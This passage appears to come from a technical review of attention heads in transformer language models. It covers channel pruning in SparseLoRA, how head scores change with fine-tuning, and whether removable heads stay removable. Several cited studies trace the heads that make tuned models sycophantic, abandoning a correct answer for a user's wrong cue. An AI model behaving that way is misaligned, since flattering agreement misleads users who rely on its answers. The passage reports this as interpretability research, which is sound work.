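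To save work, the GPU cuts columns out of a weight matrix and multiplies what is left by all the tokens in a batch together, so those tokens have to use the same columns. In Khaki and colleagues' maths experiments, a batch held eight texts of up to 512 tokens, so as many as 4,096 tokens shared one set of columns. Hu and colleagues' routers chose heads token by token during training, which rules out this simple saving.

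### Dropping whole heads during training

Khaki and colleagues tested the removal of whole heads as one way to speed up LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds a correction:

$$y = xW + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,xAB$$

Here $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices (32 in these experiments) and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant (64). The frozen part, $xW$, accounts for nearly all the arithmetic, so they thinned out that part and left the correction alone.

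In the test, they kept 10% of the query and key computation, either as whole heads or as single channels. A channel is one number in a token's query or key vector. A layer of LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 query channels, divided among 32 heads. They scored channel $i$ by its attention norm,

$$s_i = \lVert Q_{\cdot i}\rVert_2 \;\lVert K_{\cdot i}\rVert_2$$

where each norm runs over every token in the batch. An attention score is a sum over channels of a query entry times a key entry, so a channel in which either entry is always small adds little to any score. They fine-tuned on Math10K, a collection of school maths problems, and averaged accuracy over three maths tests.

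| Query and key computation kept (10%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Channels with the largest attention norm | 80.7% |
| Channels with the largest ordinary norm | 79.8% |
| Whole heads with the largest attention norm | 79.6% |
| Random channels | 79.1% |

Whole heads scored 1.1 points lower than well-chosen channels and half a point higher than random ones. Khaki and colleagues take this as confirmation that dropping heads is too coarse for fine-tuning, but gaps this small are weak evidence. Ordinary LoRA on LLaMA3-8B scored 81.0% on the same data in their main results, 80.0% in a comparison with another method and 79.9% in a test of which matrices to adapt. The baseline's own scores therefore differed by about 1.1 points, as much as the gap between heads and well-chosen channels. Each figure averages the middle three of five runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

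Even if the gap is real, it may not come from heads changing roles. Keeping 10% of the channels lets every head retain a rough version of its attention, while keeping 10% of the heads leaves about three per layer. That would lower performance even if every head had the same role for every token. The test also ranked heads by attention norm rather than evenness, and didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

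Khaki and colleagues ran the value and output matrices in full, and a head without queries and keys attends evenly, as in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's pruned GPT-2. Apart from whatever LoRA's correction adds, the 79.6% may therefore describe training in which about 29 of 32 heads per layer had become uniform instead of being removed. The thinning also stops when training ends, so the model took the maths tests with all its heads working normally. The figure therefore measures how well a model learns from approximate attention, not how well it predicts without some of its heads.

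### What *SparseLoRA* does instead

The full method works on channels in both attention and feed-forward layers. Finding the best channels exactly would require much of the computation that the method is meant to avoid, so Khaki and colleagues approximate. Before training, they use singular value decomposition to compress each weight matrix into the product of two narrow matrices. During training, they multiply the batch by these narrow matrices to get approximate queries, keys and activations, score the channels, and run the original matrices with only the best ones. This adds 0.8% to the running time. On the maths tests, channels chosen this way gave a score of 81.1%, against 81.4% for channels chosen from the exact values. Unlike the predictors in *Deja Vu*, the approximation needs no training, which Khaki and colleagues hope makes it less dependent on the kind of text.

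They also exempt the parts of training that are most easily harmed. The earlier layers stay whole. On the maths data, LLaMA3-8B used all its attention channels up to layer 14, though the method cut 99% of the feed-forward channels from layer 3 on. The first 5–10% of training steps run in full, and so do the output tokens, meaning the tokens of the answer that the model is learning to write. The treatment of output tokens made the largest difference:

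| Tokens computed in full | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 47.1% |
| A random set, as many as the output tokens | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| The output tokens | 86.9% | 81.1% |

Khaki and colleagues attribute the contrast to the maths data having more output tokens. Those tokens matter for the claim about uniform heads because they are the ones the model is being trained to predict. *SparseLoRA* skips nothing at those tokens, so its success is no evidence that a model can skip heads there. The 34-point loss when they thinned the output tokens too is more relevant. However, that result combines the effects of thinning attention and feed-forward channels, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from heads.

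With these exemptions, the method nearly matched ordinary LoRA:

| Model and data | Arithmetic needed | Speed | LoRA | *SparseLoRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 73% | 1.2× | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B, maths | 70% | 1.3× | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B, maths | 46% | 1.6× | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, commonsense | 65% | 1.3× | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B, commonsense | 61% | 1.3× | 84.7% | 85.0% |
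| LLaMA3-8B, commonsense | 65% | 1.3× | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Results were similar for code and following instructions. When Khaki and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, the best LoRA run beat the best *SparseLoRA* run by 0.2 points on maths and 0.3 on commonsense.

### Scores before and after tuning

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how heads behave in base and fine-tuned models. For OLMo-2-7B, they compared the base model with three later versions: one after supervised tuning on example answers, one after preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and one after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also compared Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, they collected the twelve inactivity scores of every head, then compared the distributions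 of these scores across versions.

Their yardstick was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the scores of one model to reproduce those of the other. If both models have $n$ heads, one sorts each list of scores and averages the gaps:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\big|$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest scores in the two models. On every score, tuned models were closest to their own base models, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes little to no change in attention behaviour.

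Sorting the scores discards which head had which score. Suppose four heads have normalized entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 before tuning, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. The sorted lists are identical, so the distance is zero, though every head has gone from focused to diffuse or the reverse. The study also found near-zero distances on most scores between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even though these models were trained separately and differ in size, so no head in one corresponds to a particular head in another.

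Fine-tuning is unlikely to make most heads switch roles, because it starts from the base model's heads and usually changes the weights only slightly. The stable distributions are some evidence that most heads kept their roles, but they can't rule out that a minority traded roles. The entropy score also averages over all the attention rows for a text, so a head could keep the same score even if its row for the predicted token changed.

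Gu and colleagues counted heads with a first-token sink in base and chat models:

| Heads with a sink | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |

In LLaMA3-8B, almost every head had a sink both before and after fine-tuning, so few heads could have swapped roles. Gu and colleagues call the effect of tuning insignificant, but in Mistral-7B the number of heads with a sink fell by about 94 out of 1,024. The count doesn't show where those heads' attention went.

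An earlier comparison, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), measured how much instruction tuning changed attention in LLaMA models. Of the tuned models, only Vicuna 13B differed from its base by more than the paper's reference value, whereas increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention a lot. The paper uses the same measure to compare models with different numbers of heads, so the measure presumably averages over heads and can also miss changes in individual heads.

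### Following the same head through tuning

Fine-tuning leaves the number and order of heads unchanged, so layer 15, head 14 of a base model corresponds to the head at the same position in its tuned version. Several studies have used this to check whether heads with a known role keep it.

Wu and colleagues compared heads' retrieval scores, which measure how often each head copies from the planted fact, across models. The scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, including chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, and below 0.1 between unrelated model families. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Much of the agreement probably comes from a few very strong heads, since roughly half or more of all heads never copy.

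Further training can add heads to a role without removing any. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), 0.6-billion-parameter models went through a second stage of pretraining. In one design, the average number of retrieval heads rose from four to seven, and all the original ones kept their role. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for heads that represent which task a prompt sets. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B had largely the same heads of this kind, but the base versions had fewer for most tasks.

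Tuning can also change how much effect a head has. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied why a model abandons a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question with and without the user's opinion, then replaced one head's output in the opinion run with its output from the other run. If the model went back to its original answer, that head had carried the opinion. A small group of heads in the earlier layers carried most of the opinion's effect. Seven of the ten strongest heads were the same in the base model, but there the top ten had only about half as much effect.

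#### Attention can change when a head's own weights do not

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed such heads across training stages. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model that had been right switched to that option, which they call caving. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the switches, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

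They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the tuned model. Caving barely changed, so the difference between the two models lay elsewhere. A head computes its attention from vectors that earlier layers write, so tuning those layers can change what the head attends to while the head itself stays almost the same.

Gupta and colleagues tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no misleading cues. In chat format, the tuned model gave in to misleading cues as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples, and the heads that read the cue attended to it more often. Prompting alone could produce part of this effect. With eight ordinary chat turns placed before the question, the untuned base model gave in 69% of the time on one set of questions, up from 22%.

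These results make it harder to compare heads before and after tuning. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so a comparison in that format seems to show that tuning created the behaviour. In plain text, which both versions can process, the base models often followed the cue already, and the heads were already present. A head that looks idle in a base model may be idle only because the prompt uses a format the model never learned.

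Gupta and colleagues compared attention patterns before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of tuning. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, cues had a stronger effect after this stage than after the preference tuning before it. The researchers ran each version with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers, on the same prompt. For cues that suggested an answer, this moved the strength of the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Swapping the patterns in 20 random sets of six layers in each model moved it less than 30% of the way. Those sets were chosen to avoid the layers holding the important heads, after earlier random sets in Tulu that included one such layer had moved the effect as much as the middle layers did.

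Reinforcement learning changed attention enough to alter answers on identical text. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated the attention patterns were before and after training. Their measure of a head, like the retrieval score, depends only on which token gets the most weight. The swaps cover only multiple-choice questions and one pair of versions from each of two training recipes.

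In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026), one head's attention pattern changed greatly with the input alone. The method adapts a model to a task by learning how much to amplify each head. Layer 15, head 14 got a large boost on every dataset, but layer 14, head 11 got one only on the task of detecting phishing links. On that task, its attention from the final token went entirely to the word "Phishing". On the other datasets, its attention was scattered with no clear pattern. Someone who sorted heads on those other datasets might have judged this one dispensable before fine-tuning the model to detect phishing links, the task that needs it.

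### Heads that appear during post-training

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the strongest claim that training changes which heads matter. For each version of a model, the study estimates how much every connection between the model's parts affects its output on competition maths problems, and keeps the connections with the largest effects as a circuit. Heads in the circuit count as active, and heads that are active only after training count as "emergent".

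*Thinking Sparks!* reports different patterns for different kinds of training:

- **Distillation**, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, kept about two thirds of the original active heads and added many new ones.
- **Supervised tuning** of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions also added many heads. About half of them had appeared by step 100, and most stayed to the end.
- **Reinforcement learning** on the same model switched heads on and off as the reward rose and fell, and ended with only a few new ones.

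A head can enter the circuit without changing role. The method keeps a fixed number of connections, so a head can enter because it rose slightly in the ranking or because another head fell. The base and trained models also process different text, because each circuit starts from answers in that model's own style. This difference may explain some of the apparent change in heads, for the reason Gupta and colleagues' chat turns illustrate.

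Tests on the base model support this doubt, since the heads that reinforcement learning had supposedly activated already affected the model's scores before any such training. Halving the output of these heads lowered the base model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 13.3% to 3.3%, and raised its score on the MATH problems from 56% to 63%.

The ablations in the distilled models are hard to interpret. Zeroing five to ten emergent heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a similar ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and zeroing two other groups of heads raised it by similar amounts. Each run sampled its answers at random, so chance could account for changes of this size. The result was much clearer for supervised tuning, where zeroing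 about ten emergent heads cut every score sharply, often to nearly zero. Those heads either became essential during tuning or were essential from the start.

### Whether removable heads stay removable

Anyone pruning a model needs to know whether the heads a base model can do without are still unnecessary after tuning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their removal tests on tuned models, and the share of heads they could remove changed more than the heads' stable distributions would suggest. The table gives the largest share they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1% of the full model's, using the best score other than first-token weight.

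| Base → instruction-tuned | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.1% → 13.0% | 17.4% → 25.8% | 11.6% → 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% → 11.0% | 17.9% → 25.4% | 17.1% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 11.5% | 15.7% → 8.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.3% → 19.5% | 22.7% → 26.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

Fine-tuning made more heads removable in two models and fewer in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction of the change depended on the test. For OLMo-2 on MMLU, nearly all of the increase came during supervised tuning, which brought the share of removable heads to 19.0%. On PIQA, the share fell to 15.9% during supervised and preference tuning, then rose to 26.8% in the final version.

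Part of this movement is probably noise. The share depends on when accuracy drops one point below the full model's, and accuracy falls slowly as heads are removed. If it falls by a tenth of a point for each 1% of heads removed, a chance difference of half a point in accuracy changes the share by five percentage points. Still, the results don't support assuming that a safe pruning level for a base model is also safe for its tuned version.

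The shares also don't show whether the same heads are involved before and after tuning. On MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove about 175 heads from Llama-3.1-8B and 112 from its instruction-tuned version. The two sets would share about 19 heads by chance if tuning had completely reshuffled them, and all 112 if it had only reduced their number. The published figures are compatible with either. Because the method picks heads afresh for each input, any comparison would have to use the same questions for both models.

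*Thinking Sparks!* also tests heads that were active in the base model's circuit but had dropped out of the distilled model's. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing these heads cut the score on AMC, another maths competition, from 66.2% to 53.0%, a larger drop than zeroing the emergent heads caused. At least some of the heads therefore still mattered after leaving the circuit. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing them raised the score slightly, from 81.9% to 83.1%.

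None of these studies zeroed, after tuning, the heads that could be removed from the base model with little effect. They also tracked heads already known to copy facts, pass on opinions or solve maths problems, which are the easiest to track and probably among the least likely to lose their role. Nobody has tracked the heads that spread their attention evenly in a base model through tuning, so it is unknown how many still do so afterwards.
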